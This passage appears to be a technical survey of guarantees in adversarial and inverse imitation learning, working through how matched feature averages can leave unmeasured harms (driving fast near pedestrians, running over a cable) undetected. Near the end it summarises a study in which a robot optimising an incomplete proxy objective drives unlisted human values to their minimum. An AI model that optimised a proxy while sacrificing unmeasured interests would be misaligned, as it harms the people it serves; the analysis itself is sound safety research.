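The coefficient can also be very large. Suppose the only discriminators are the cart's speed v, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a learned score 0.99v + 0.01g, where g is 1 when the cart is close to a person. Then g equals 100 times the score minus 99 times the speed, so its coefficient is 100 + 99 = 199. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 199 extra close steps in a 100-step run. The cost is in the span, but the guarantee is useless unless training reduces ε to about 0.00005.

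Xu and colleagues define the coefficient as a total weight, which is why two functions can give 199, although they describe it as the minimum number of functions needed to represent the reward. The coefficient also depends on units. Doubling every function in the class halves it and doubles ε, so a reported ε is hard to interpret without the coefficient for the cost in question. That coefficient can't be computed from the recordings, because they don't include the true cost. But an engineer who suspects a particular harm can express it as a cost and calculate its coefficient. If no weighted sum of discriminators equals that cost, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

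### Reward moments and action-value moments

So far every discriminator has measured something about a single step. Swamy and colleagues also consider functions that measure long-run consequences. The action value Q^π(s,a) of a policy π is the expected total cost from now until the end of the run if the policy takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Write Q(s, π) for the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that π would choose. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, then expresses the imitation gap in two ways:

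gap = E over the demonstrator's runs of Σₜ [ Q^π(sₜ, π) − Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) ],

gap = E over the imitator's runs of Σₜ [ Q^D(sₜ, aₜ) − Q^D(sₜ, D) ],

where π is the imitator and D is now the demonstrator's policy. The first line needs only recorded states, so Swamy and colleagues call the corresponding averages off-policy action-value moments. The second needs the imitator's own runs, along with a demonstrator who can be asked what it would do in the states that the imitator reaches. These are on-policy action-value moments. The learner doesn't know Q^π or Q^D, so in both cases training guards against the worst function in a class, just as it does with ordinary costs (which the paper calls reward moments).

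| Moments | What training needs | What the class must contain | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The imitator's own runs | The true cost | Order εT |
| Off-policy action-value | Recordings only | The action values of the true cost under every policy the learner might choose | Order εT² |
| On-policy action-value | The imitator's own runs and a demonstrator who answers queries | The action values of the true cost under the demonstrator's policy | Order εHT |

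The extra factor of T in the off-policy bound comes from action values, which can each include up to T steps of cost. Swamy and colleagues divide these functions by 2T before measuring ε, so an error of ε is an error of 2Tε per step in the original units and 2T²ε over the run. They also use the cliff environment, where one wrong action costs 1 at every later step, to show that this bound can't be improved in general. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, an imitator could make this mistake at the first step with probability εT = 0.1. Its error averaged over the 100 recorded states is only 0.001, but its expected cost is about 10. Matching reward moments to the same accuracy would limit the cost to something on the order of 0.1, because that comparison includes the steps after the mistake.

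H, the recoverability constant, bounds how much a single arbitrary action can change the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When the demonstrator can undo any mistake in a step or two, H is small and the on-policy bound is nearly as good as the one for reward moments. In the cliff example, H is about T. Swamy and colleagues stress that recoverability depends on the class as well as on the demonstrator. If a cart takes a wrong turn and breaks a crate, a good driver can make up the lost time within a few steps, but the broken glass stays on the floor until the end of the run. A class that measures only lateness would give a small H, and so a small bound, because it leaves out the glass.

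Matching reward moments gives the best bound but is harder to optimise. In a tree-shaped environment with three actions at each of 20 steps, it can mean searching 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) action sequences. The action-value methods choose among three actions at each of 20 given states, or 60 options in total.

### Why action values depend on the environment

A designer who can specify the right cost may still be unable to specify its action values, because those also depend on the policy and the environment. Suppose a cart at a junction can turn left into a corridor that takes ten steps to cross, and the cost is 1 for each step close to a person. A policy that drives down the middle is close to someone on 30% of those steps, so the action value of turning left, counted over the corridor, is 3. A policy that keeps to the wall is close to someone on 10% of the steps, so its action value is 1.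 If the warehouse opens a packing station in the corridor, both values change even though the cost function stays the same.

One cost therefore produces a different action-value function for each policy and each environment. Swamy and colleagues say that the off-policy class can be far more complex than the reward class because it has to capture both the dynamics and the choices of any policy. The on-policy class is smaller because it involves only the demonstrator's policy, but it still depends on the dynamics.

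Moving to action values does not remove the assumption about costs. Both action-value classes start from the reward class and add up its members over time, so a harm missing from the reward class will usually have its action values missing too. (Behavioural cloning, which fits the demonstrator's actions directly, also falls under the off-policy bound, although likelihood-based analyses of it need no list of costs.)

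### What "all the moments" requires

When they introduce the problem, Swamy and colleagues write that if all the moments match perfectly, the imitation gap must go to zero "regardless of the unknown reward function". Read literally, this is correct, because the possible test functions include an indicator for each state-action pair (1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere), and matching the averages of all these indicators makes the learner's and expert's occupancy measures equal.

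For the warehouse grid, that means 12,500 averages, one of which follows from the rest because they sum to 1. If the state also includes the positions of two people on the same grid, there are about 78 billion. The paper's theorems assume a finite-dimensional class (a footnote extends them to kernel spaces), but no such class contains every cost in a continuous environment. The paper's introduction has the more careful version, in which the learner matches the demonstrator on a class that includes the demonstrator's objective.

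Even when every cost is in the span of the discriminators, small matching errors can make the guarantee useless. Suppose the discriminators are the 12,500 single-pair indicators, which span every cost, and training matches each average to within ε = 0.001. A cost that is 1 on half of the pairs and 0 on the other half has a compatible coefficient of 6,250, so the bound on the gap is 6.25 per step, even though the cost never exceeds 1. If the class instead contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, any cost between 0 and 1 has a coefficient of at most ½, and the same ε would limit the gap to 0.0005 per step. Spanning every cost is therefore much weaker than comparing the two policies on every cost directly, unless ε is exactly zero, which a finite set of recordings can't guarantee.

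### What recent theorems assume about the true reward

Newer work has mostly improved the bounds on how many recordings and how much practice a learner needs. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a learner that also fits a model of the environment. In each round, the learner tries out its current policy and updates an adversarial reward from a class R. It then keeps the environment models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy and model that together give the highest predicted reward. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that R contains the true reward, that the model class contains the true dynamics and that the policy class contains the optimal policy. Their guarantee keeps the largest gap between expert and learner, over all rewards in R, within a chosen tolerance. It covers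 the true reward only because they assume that R contains it.

The number of demonstrations in this guarantee grows with the logarithm of the size of R. Li and colleagues point out that the learner needs no demonstrations when R contains a single reward, much as in Syed and colleagues' case of a single feature. A smaller class therefore makes the theorem look more efficient, but the designer has to know more about the reward in advance.

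The paper also tests a neural-network version with 64 recorded runs per task. On a simulated humanoid, it scored 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the demonstrator and 1,614 for generative adversarial imitation learning. These scores use the benchmark's own reward, and the comparison doesn't establish whether the networks could represent that reward. The result is good evidence that the method can learn this task, but it doesn't test the guarantee for the worst reward in a class or show what happens for rewards outside the class.

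Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards that are linear in given features, and their main bounds hold under misspecification, where the class may contain no reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. This drops the other condition in Ho and Ermon's passage, not the membership assumption. Without such a reward, the learner approaches the best imitation that the reward class can produce, which may still differ from the demonstrator. If some reward in the class explains the behaviour, the distributions of whole runs converge, and the guarantee also covers costs outside the class.

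*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a class that contains every reward with values between 0 and 1 at each state, action and time step, rather than one built from a short feature list. Any bounded reward therefore belongs to the class after rescaling. The proof uses this membership in one line. In each round after the first, the adversary picks the reward in the class that gives the imitator the largest shortfall compared with the recordings. Because the true reward is also in the class, the imitator's shortfall on it can't be larger.

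Their contribution is a better starting point for training. They first fit a policy to the demonstrator's actions by behavioural cloning, then use the logarithm of its action probabilities as the initial reward. To justify this, they assume the demonstrator is soft-optimal for the true reward, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities equals the true reward plus terms that cancel along a run, apart from one that depends only on the starting state. Two policies therefore differ in performance by the same amount under both rewards.

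Soft-optimality is a strong assumption about people, and it concerns what the demonstrator was pursuing. It matters less for harms, because the bound for pretraining the policy alone relies on membership, not soft-optimality, and covers any harm scaled to lie between 0 and 1, even one to which the demonstrator was indifferent. The proven speed-up from pretraining the reward applies only to the reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

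This broad coverage requires a finite table of states and actions, and the bound depends on the table's size. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions and runs of 20 steps, the estimation term alone requires about 1.9 million recorded runs to get within a tenth of the largest possible total (with δ = 0.05). Xu, Chen and colleagues leave the extension beyond tables to future work. Their experiments use eight continuous control tasks, which have no such table, and the reward must again come from a restricted family of functions.

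## How much harm can a close match leave undetected?

The theorem of Xu and colleagues gives no bound for a cost outside the span of the discriminators, but the gap is still limited. A harm that is either 0 or 1 at each step can occur at most T times in a run of T steps, and the matched averages often lower that limit. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the discriminators can approximate the harm and on how the demonstrator behaves.

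### Fast driving near a pedestrian

Suppose a car drives for 1,000 steps, and a pedestrian is near in 10% of them whatever the car does. The two features are "fast", which is 1 when the car is driving fast, and "near", which is 1 when a pedestrian is near. The harm is driving fast near a pedestrian. The demonstrator drives fast in half of all steps, but never when a pedestrian is near.

| Steps out of 1,000 | Demonstrator | Imitator that ignores pedestrians | Worst exact match |
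|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, pedestrian near | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Fast, nobody near | 500 | 450 | 400 |
| Slow, pedestrian near | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Slow, nobody near | 400 | 450 | 500 |

In every column, the car drives fast in 500 steps and has a pedestrian near in 100, so both imitators match both averages exactly and have zero matching error. The first imitator in effect flips a coin at each step to choose its speed, and it does harm in 50 steps. The second drives fast whenever a pedestrian is near and in four ninths of the other steps. It does harm in 100 steps, and no policy could do worse, because a pedestrian is near in only 100.

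Each column has four entries. The total, the number of fast steps and the number of steps with a pedestrian near fix three of them, which leaves one free number: d, the steps in the first row. Any exact match differs from the demonstrator by +d, −d, −d and +d down the column. The product fast × near is 1 in the first row and 0 elsewhere, so its average reveals d. Any cost that depends only on these two properties has the form

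c = b + w₁·fast + w₂·near + w₃·(fast × near).

For an exact match, the first three terms contribute nothing to the gap, so the gap equals w₃·d. A cost that adds a penalty for speed to a penalty for being near people has w₃ = 0, so the guarantee covers it fully. The discriminator class lacks only the product of the two features, and adding it as a third feature would force d to zero.

The gap is much larger with ten features than with two. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, so the space of possible cost functions over them has 1,024 dimensions. Constants and the features themselves span only 11 of these, which leaves 1,013 uncovered.

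Levine, Popović and Koltun used a very similar task in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Their simulated driver goes as fast as possible, but never exceeds double the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. They note that the reward is nonlinear because it connects the police and speed features. Their method, which can learn such a reward, was only modestly better than linear methods on the highway where it was trained, at least when the features were discrete. It was much better on new highways. Leaving the product of these features out of the reward therefore need not do much damage under the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded.

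A matched average can hide where the speeding happens. In the online supplement to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, one learner had exactly the demonstrator's average speed, 2.410, but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the demonstrator avoided. This learner was not a feature matcher, and its other averages were still some way off the demonstrator's, so the case only illustrates the problem.

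### Perfect matching, opposite behaviour

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners that match feature averages but can't observe everything the reward depends on. In its simplest example, a row of five cells has rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right (up to scaling), and the learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average reward of 0.75. A policy that moves left and alternates between the first two cells matches it perfectly on that feature but averages −0.75.

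With this learner, a teacher does better in the worst case by demonstrating a mediocre policy. If the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between cells 3 and 4, the average is 0.25. The only other deterministic policy that matches this one alternates between cells 3 and 2 and averages −0.25.

To measure the danger, Haug and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum w·φ of the true features, with weights of length 1. The learner sees only Aφ, where A is a matrix that may drop or mix features. A direction v is invisible if Av = 0. The teaching risk ρ is the length of the part of w that lies in invisible directions, so it runs from 0, when the learner can see everything that matters, to 1, when it can see none of it. If the learner matches its own feature expectations to within τ, the gap in total reward is less than

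τ/σ + ρ · (largest distance between any two policies' true feature expectations),

where σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a direction at right angles to the invisible ones.

In the pedestrian example, the true features are fast, near and their product, and the harm is the product, so ρ = 1. The two policies furthest apart are always driving fast and always driving slowly, at a distance of about 1,005, so the theorem's bound on harm exceeds the number of steps. Haug and colleagues also give a tighter bound for exact matches, which uses the distance between the actual demonstrator and imitator. For the worst exact match, that distance is 100, which is the correct value for the harm, but computing it requires measuring the product.

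### A bound for any cost

A more general bound comes from approximating the cost by something the discriminators can represent. Take any function g = b + w₁f₁ + … + w_nf_n in their span. Let W be its total weight |w₁| + … + |w_n|, and let e be the largest difference between c and g at any state and action. Then

⟨ν, c⟩ − ⟨μ, c⟩ = (⟨ν, g⟩ − ⟨μ, g⟩) + (⟨ν, c − g⟩ − ⟨μ, c − g⟩) ≤ Wε + 2e.

The first bracket is at most Wε, by the argument behind the compatible coefficient. In the second, each average of c − g lies between −e and e, so the two averages differ by at most 2e. Since this works for every g, the best choice gives

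gap per step ≤ min over g in the span of [ W(g)·ε + 2·e(g) ].

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove this inequality for generative adversarial networks in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), but the proof uses nothing specific to images. A closer approximation usually needs a larger weight W, so reducing one term usually increases the other. If the approximation error falls as 1/W, the smallest possible bound is 2√(2ε). At ε = 0.01 that is 0.28 per step, and reducing it tenfold requires a matching error a hundred times smaller.

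When ε reaches zero, the weight no longer matters and only 2e remains. The smallest possible e is the representation error of the class for that cost.

For the pedestrian harm, the best approximation is

g = ½·fast + ½·near − ¼.

The function g equals ¾ when the car is fast and a pedestrian is near, ¼ when only one of these holds, and −¼ when neither does. The harm is 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the same four situations, so g is off by ¼ in all four. No function in the span has a smaller maximum error. For any function in the span, adding the errors in the first and last rows of the table and subtracting those in the middle two cancels the constant and both features, leaving 1. At least one of the four errors must therefore be ¼ or more in size.

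The total weight of g is 1, so the bound is ε + ½ per step. For an exact match, the bound is 500 steps out of 1,000, which is five times the true worst case of 100.

The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every demonstrator. If a pedestrian were near in half of all steps, a demonstrator who drove fast exactly when nobody was near would do no harm. An imitator that drove fast exactly when somebody was near would match both averages and do harm in 500 steps.

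A different cost shows that the factor of 2 can't be improved in general. The cost of being x metres from a person is now 1/x, for distances from 1 to 100 metres, and distance is the only discriminator. The demonstrator always stays 10 metres away. The imitator spends ten of every eleven steps at 1 metre and the other at 100 metres, so its average distance is also 10 metres. Its average cost is 0.91 and the demonstrator's is 0.1, a gap of 0.81. The best straight-line approximation to 1/x on this range has a largest error of 0.405, exactly half the gap.

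This is a case of a known identity that appears in an appendix to *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). If two distributions on an interval have the same averages of x, x², …, x^L, the largest possible gap between their averages of a continuous function is twice the error of the function's best approximation by a polynomial of degree L. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) contains a short proof. The best polynomial's error reaches its maximum size at L + 2 points, where the polynomial is alternately too low and too high. One distribution is placed on the points where it is too low and the other on those where it is too high, with weights that make all L averages agree. In the distance example, the points are 1, 10 and 100 metres. Matching the averages of the first ten powers of distance, rather than distance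 alone, would reduce the largest possible gap from 0.81 to about 0.13.

### When degradation is not graceful

Abbeel and Ng considered costs outside the span in 2004. They write that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a residual, their algorithm "still enjoys a graceful degradation of performance" and does worse than the demonstrator by at most the order of the largest residual. "The order of" leaves out the factor of 2 from the bound above and the effective planning horizon, which matters because errors add up over the run. With the discount factor of 0.99 from their gridworld, a residual of size e at every step can produce a total gap of up to 200e.

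Syed and Schapire define the representation error ε_R as the largest difference, over all states, between the true reward and the best weighted sum that their assumptions allow. Their guarantee includes the term 2ε_R/(1−γ). The designer chooses a tolerance for the imitator's total shortfall, from which the theorem subtracts this term and smaller terms for approximate planning and for cutting runs short. A third of what is left determines how many rounds and recordings the algorithm needs, and if nothing is left, no number of them is enough for the guarantee to hold.

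The guarantee weakens only slightly for costs that the features nearly reproduce everywhere. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 1 when the cart touches a person to 0 at ten metres, and the features record the distance in one-metre bins. The cost varies by 0.1 within a bin, so the best single value for the bin is off by at most 0.05. The bound for an exact match is twice that, or 0.1 per step.

However, harms are often all-or-nothing, with a value of 1 when the harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't. If a harmful and a harmless situation have the same value for every feature, any g in the span also has the same value for both, so it must be off by at least ½ in one of them. The term 2e is then at least 1 per step, which makes the bound uninformative because the harm can't exceed 1 per step anyway.

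One such pair of situations is enough to make the bound vacuous, however rarely any policy reaches it, because the representation error is a maximum over states. In the earlier language-model example, the bound is vacuous for wrong doses if two medical answers have the same scores, topics and length but only one gives the right dose.

The bound also depends on which weighted sums a theorem allows. The error of ¼ for the pedestrian harm, which gives a bound of 500 steps, relies on adding a free constant to the sum. This is legitimate because constants cancel in the gap. Abbeel and Ng allow no constant and limit the total weight to 1, so the best choice is a third on each feature, which gives an error of ⅓ and a bound of 667 steps. Syed and Schapire require non-negative weights that sum to exactly 1. With the two features listed as bad, the best choice is half on each, which gives an error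 of ½ and a bound of 1,000 steps, the whole horizon. The true worst case is 100 steps.

Some work on misspecification has no such term. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) drops the assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, calling that assumption impractical, but still assumes that the reward class contains the true reward.

### Using the demonstrator's averages

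The recordings contain information that the general bound ignores. In the pedestrian example, they show that a pedestrian was near in only 10% of steps, and the harm can't happen without one. To use this fact, look for a function u in the span that is at least as large as the harm at every state and action. Then

⟨ν, c⟩ ≤ ⟨ν, u⟩ ≤ ⟨μ, u⟩ + W(u)·ε.

The first step holds because u is never below c, and the second because u is in the span. With u = near, the imitator's rate of harm is at most 0.1 + ε. This bound allows 100 harmful steps for an exact match, which is the true worst case, and 110 at ε = 0.01.

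Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, show that this method gives the tightest possible limit. They study a different problem, how a learning algorithm can test whether its data come close enough to the distribution it assumes, and their discriminators are products of the input variables up to some degree. They prove that approximately matching the averages of these products limits the change in a yes-or-no function's average to a given amount exactly when two polynomials, one never below the function and one never above it, have averages and weights that establish that limit. With finitely many states and actions, linear-programming duality gives the same result for any list of discriminators. The best u therefore gives the largest harm that any distribution with matching averages could produce. The largest harm from a real imitator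 may be smaller, because it can only produce distributions that the environment permits.

The function u has to lie above the harm everywhere, including in situations that the demonstrator never enters. Gollakota and colleagues contrast this with the usual requirement in learning theory, that an approximation be close on average under a known distribution. In the pedestrian example, the demonstrator never drives fast near a pedestrian, so the function that is 0 everywhere meets the usual requirement perfectly. An engineer who measured its error on the recordings would find zero, but the imitator could still do harm in 100 steps.

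Upper functions also give a more useful answer when harmful and harmless situations look alike. Any u in the span must be at least 1 for every combination of feature values that can occur with the harm. Even if training matched the frequency of every combination, the harm could therefore be as frequent as those combinations are in the demonstrator's behaviour. If wrong doses could occur only with feature combinations found in 3% of the demonstrations, the imitator could give a wrong dose in at most 3% of its answers. If almost any answer could include a wrong dose without a change in its features, the limit would be close to 100%. A harm that requires a rare condition the features can detect is therefore much less worrying than one that could occur anywhere.

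### Harms in a very narrow region

A harm in a narrow region can lie in the span but take too much weight to represent, as with the learned score that mixed speed and closeness. Suppose a cart drives down a corridor ten metres wide, and its sideways position x runs from 0 to 1. A cable lies along the floor in a strip one centimetre wide, or 0.001 in units of x. The harm is 1 when the cart's wheel is on the middle of the strip and falls in a straight line to 0 at the edges. The discriminators are smooth, meaning their slope is at most one.

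The harm rises from 0 to 1 over half the width of the strip, so its slope is 2,000. A weighted sum of functions with slope at most one has a slope no larger than its total weight, so representing the harm requires a total weight of 2,000. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 20 per step, even though the harm can't exceed 1.

A rougher approximation does not help. With weight W, g can rise by at most 0.0005·W between the edge of the strip and its middle, where the harm rises by 1. Twice the error is therefore at least 1 − 0.0005·W, and the whole bound is at least

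0.01·W + 1 − 0.0005·W = 1 + 0.0095·W.

It is above 1 for any positive weight, and the best choice is to use no discriminators at all.

A real imitator could be that bad. Suppose the demonstrator always drives with the wheel five centimetres to one side of the middle of the cable, and the imitator drives along the middle. The two positions differ by 0.005, so a function with slope at most one can change by at most 0.005 between them. The matching error is half of what ε = 0.01 allows, but the imitator drives on the cable at every step, while the demonstrator never does. To keep the bound below 0.05 per step, training would have to reduce ε to 0.000025, or a quarter of a millimetre.

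Smooth discriminators are a common choice. Xu and colleagues recommend a gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes in the discriminator and favours functions with slope at most one. This makes the discriminator class less rich, which reduces estimation error. On three simulated movement tasks, moderate penalties (coefficients of 0.1 or 1) gave better imitators than a coefficient of 10 or no penalty. But Xu and colleagues scored the imitators on each task's own reward, which is unlikely to reveal a narrow harm.

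### Rare harms inside the class

The bound may give little protection against a rare harm, even one that is itself a discriminator, with a coefficient of 1. Suppose the harm occurs in one of every million of the demonstrator's steps. With a matching error of 0.01, the imitator's rate could be as high as 0.010001, or 10,001 times in a million steps. The bound allows this because it limits the difference between the two rates, not their ratio. That distinction hardly matters for a common cost. If the demonstrator brakes hard in 20% of steps, the same error allows the imitator to do so in up to 21%.

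Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment gives a small example. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator never hit a car and the imitator was in collision in 0.01% of steps, a far smaller difference than in the lane features. But the simulation ran at ten steps per second, so the imitator was in collision for about 3.6 steps per hour of driving.

The demonstrator's zero collisions are also limited evidence of safe driving, because they come from a single recording of 1,200 steps. If collisions were independent from step to step, a driver who collided in one step out of a thousand on average would still have about a 30% chance of completing the recording without one.

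ε would have to be 0.000001 to guarantee that the imitator at most doubles a rate of one in a million. The sampling term in Xu and colleagues' estimation error was 0.023 for a million recorded state-action pairs, and it would take about 530 trillion pairs to reduce it to 0.000001. Multiplying the harm by 10,000 before adding it to the class would make the same ε 10,000 times as strict for that harm. But the sampling term is proportional to the largest absolute value any discriminator takes, so it would also grow 10,000-fold, and the amount of data needed in the worst case would stay the same.

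Those figures are pessimistic because the formula treats a rare event as if it were as hard to estimate as a coin flip. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee that takes the difference into account. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 per run, the number of demonstrations it requires is of order

σ² · log|R| / τ²,

up to logarithmic factors, where σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward, |R| is the size of the reward class and τ is the tolerated gap. If a harm occurs in a run with a small probability p, and its cost is 1 in those runs and 0 in the others, the variance is p(1−p), or roughly p. To limit the gap to p as well, the requirement is about p/p² = 1/p runs, where a bound that ignored the variance would need 1/p². For a harm that occurs in one run out of a million, that is about a million runs in place of a trillion, before the factor log|R|. The full saving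 requires the variance to be this small for the rewards that the bound depends on, and a class that also contains everyday costs may not satisfy that.

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows at least as fast as σ²/τ², so no method can do much better on the hardest problems. The harm would occur about once in a million runs on average.

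## Which of the matching policies does training select?

In the pedestrian example, a policy that matches both averages exactly can do harm in anywhere from 0 to 100 steps out of 1,000. The matching error is zero in every case, so it can't determine which of these policies training selects. The choice depends on something else, which may be a deliberate rule, such as a preference for random behaviour, or an accident, such as the policy that training started from. Syed and colleagues remark that in apprenticeship learning the learned policy "can be very different from the expert's policy".

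### Mixing slow trips with fast ones

Suppose a car can drive at 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 miles per hour, speed is the only feature, and harm occurs only above 40. The demonstrator always drives at 30. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy, say one that always drives at 10.

That policy is too slow, so the algorithm's first cost function rewards speed, and the best policy for that cost always drives at 50. The projection step then finds the point between 10 and 50 closest to 30, which is exactly halfway. The match is perfect, so the algorithm stops. If nobody picks a policy by hand, the imitator chooses 10 or 50 with equal probability at the start of each trip and keeps that speed for the whole trip. It therefore does harm on half of its trips, although the demonstrator never did any. No policy with an average speed of 30 could do harm more often, because every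 step at 50 needs at least one step at 10 to balance it.

The policy that training selects depends on the starting policy. If the algorithm starts at 20, it ends up driving at 20 on two thirds of trips and at 50 on the rest. If it starts at 40, it ends up mixing trips at 40 with trips at 10 and never does harm.

The planner returns only 10 or 50 because the best policy for any cost proportional to speed is the slowest or the fastest one. With more features, each round's policy is still the best one for some weighting, but a demonstrator who compromises between features may not be the best for any weighting. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that matching a suboptimal demonstrator requires a mixture of policies, that many mixtures match, and that Abbeel and Ng offer no way to choose between them.

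Mixing extremes raises the average of any cost that grows at an increasing rate with the feature. Braking distance, for instance, grows roughly with the square of speed, and the average squared speed is 1,300 for the coin flip against 900 for the demonstrator. The mixture lowers some other costs, and would eliminate a harm that occurred only at a speed of 30.

Syed and colleagues prove that any such mixture has an equivalent policy that needs no coin flip at the start. In each state, this policy takes each action as often as the mixture does on average. On an open road, it would choose between 10 and 50 again at every step. Its occupancy measure is the same as the mixture's, so the expected harm is too, but every trip now includes some of that harm.

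Human inspection is probably a better safeguard here. Anyone who looked at the two policies would see that neither drives like the demonstrator, and could take the harm into account even though no feature measures it. Abbeel and Ng note that with k features the designer has to examine at most k + 1 policies, which would be 16 for their highway experiment. But no single policy in the collection need match the demonstrator. Someone who picked the policy that drives at 10 would avoid the harm but lose the guarantee for costs that penalise slowness.

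### The most random match

Ziebart and colleagues choose among the matching policies using the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's feature averages, they take the most random one, arguing that any other would show preferences that the features do not imply. In a deterministic environment, a path's probability is then proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the path's feature totals and θ the learned reward weights, so paths with the same reward are equally likely.

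They illustrate this with three routes from A to B that all have the same reward. Their maximum-entropy method takes each route a third of the time. An older model, which chooses separately at each junction, would take one route half the time, because that route branches off first and the other two share the remaining half. Suppose that route passes a school, no feature records schools, and the demonstrator always avoided that route. The maximum-entropy imitator would drive past the school on a third of its trips and the older model on half, although both match the demonstrator's features perfectly.

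For environments with chance events, the 2008 method relies on an approximation. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replace it with a version in which each action may depend only on what has happened so far. They show that the most random matching policy has the form

P(a|s) = Z(a|s) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σₐ Z(a|s),

log Z(a|s) = θ·f(s,a) + E[ log Z(s′) ],

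where s′ is the next state. This is ordinary planning, except that a soft maximum over actions takes the place of the usual one.

In the pedestrian example, nothing the car does affects when pedestrians appear. The expected value of log Z(s′) is therefore the same whether the car drives fast or slowly, and so is the term for the feature "near". All that separates the two actions is the weight on speed:

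log Z(fast|s) − log Z(slow|s) = θ_fast.

This difference doesn't depend on whether a pedestrian is near, so the imitator drives fast with the same probability in both situations. That probability must be ½ to match the demonstrator's 500 fast steps. This is the imitator that ignores pedestrians, which takes 50 harmful steps.

The maximum-entropy rule has little to do with safety. The imitator that ignores pedestrians has an entropy of 1 bit per step. The safest exact match never drives fast near a pedestrian and drives fast at random in five ninths of the other steps. It has an entropy of 0.89 bits per step, as does the most harmful exact match. Maximizing entropy therefore rules out both by the same margin.

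With only these two features, the selected policy makes the harmful combination as common as it would be if speed and pedestrians were independent, which can be close to the worst case. If the demonstrator drove fast in 90% of steps, exactly when nobody was near, the maximum-entropy imitator would do harm in 90% of the steps when someone was near. In the speed example, the rule does better than the coin flip because it chooses each of the five speeds equally often, so it does harm in a fifth of steps.

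The 2010 paper also gives a worst-case guarantee, but only for prediction. Of all policies, the maximum-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over every demonstrator with the given feature averages. Log-loss is larger when a forecaster gave a lower probability to what actually happened. If a driver is known only to drive fast half the time, predicting "fast" with probability ½ is sensible, but the guarantee does not show that driving fast with probability ½ is a good way to drive.

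Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 experiment gives some idea of how closely such a model follows people in ways its features don't list. They used about 13,000 taxi trips in Pittsburgh and described each road segment with 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. Given the start and end of a held-out trip, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, so most of the resemblance probably came from the road network and the known destination. The resemblance should therefore be reassuring only where the environment leaves few alternatives.

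### Rewards for doing more than matching

An engineer who wants the imitator to improve on the demonstrator in some respect may add a task reward to the matching objective. Suppose the reward is for short trips, and driving fast saves slightly more time near pedestrians than elsewhere, perhaps because the car gets through a crossing before the lights change. If the reward depends only on speed and pedestrians, then among exact matches it varies only with the number of harmful steps. Each harmful step increases the reward, however slightly, so the highest-reward exact match has all 100. If driving fast saved slightly less time near pedestrians than elsewhere, the highest-reward exact match would have none.

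An entropy bonus weakens this effect. If the extra reward for each fast step near a pedestrian is twice the weight on entropy (measured with natural logarithms), the best exact match does harm in 86 steps, still well above the 50 from entropy alone.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of pressure in a general model. A state of the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared limit, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and keeps improving the proxy as far as it can.

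Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a listed one, and score higher. In their example, a website has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and the person's utility is their sum, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. If none can fall below zero, a robot that maximises revenue plus engagement raises these two to 7.1 each and drives the others to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while the person's utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

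The second theorem gives the condition for such losses to have no limit. For every level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every proxy that omits an attribute and every level of utility, optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below that level when the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

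The argument doesn't apply to an imitator that only has to match the listed attributes. The argument's first step lowers an unlisted attribute to raise a listed one, and for this imitator that increase would be an error. Once its speed is right, the imitator gains nothing by sacrificing safety for speed, although nothing prevents it from doing so.

Syed and Schapire's game comes closer, because its learner maximizes its smallest margin over the demonstrator on any listed feature. The theorem requires a proxy that rises whenever any single listed attribute rises, and the smallest margin doesn't always do so. But the learner can still increase that margin if it can spread the freed resources over all the listed features, so the same reasoning applies. For example, if speed were the only listed feature and counted as good, the best policy in the game would drive fast at every step and do harm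 in all 100 steps with a pedestrian near.

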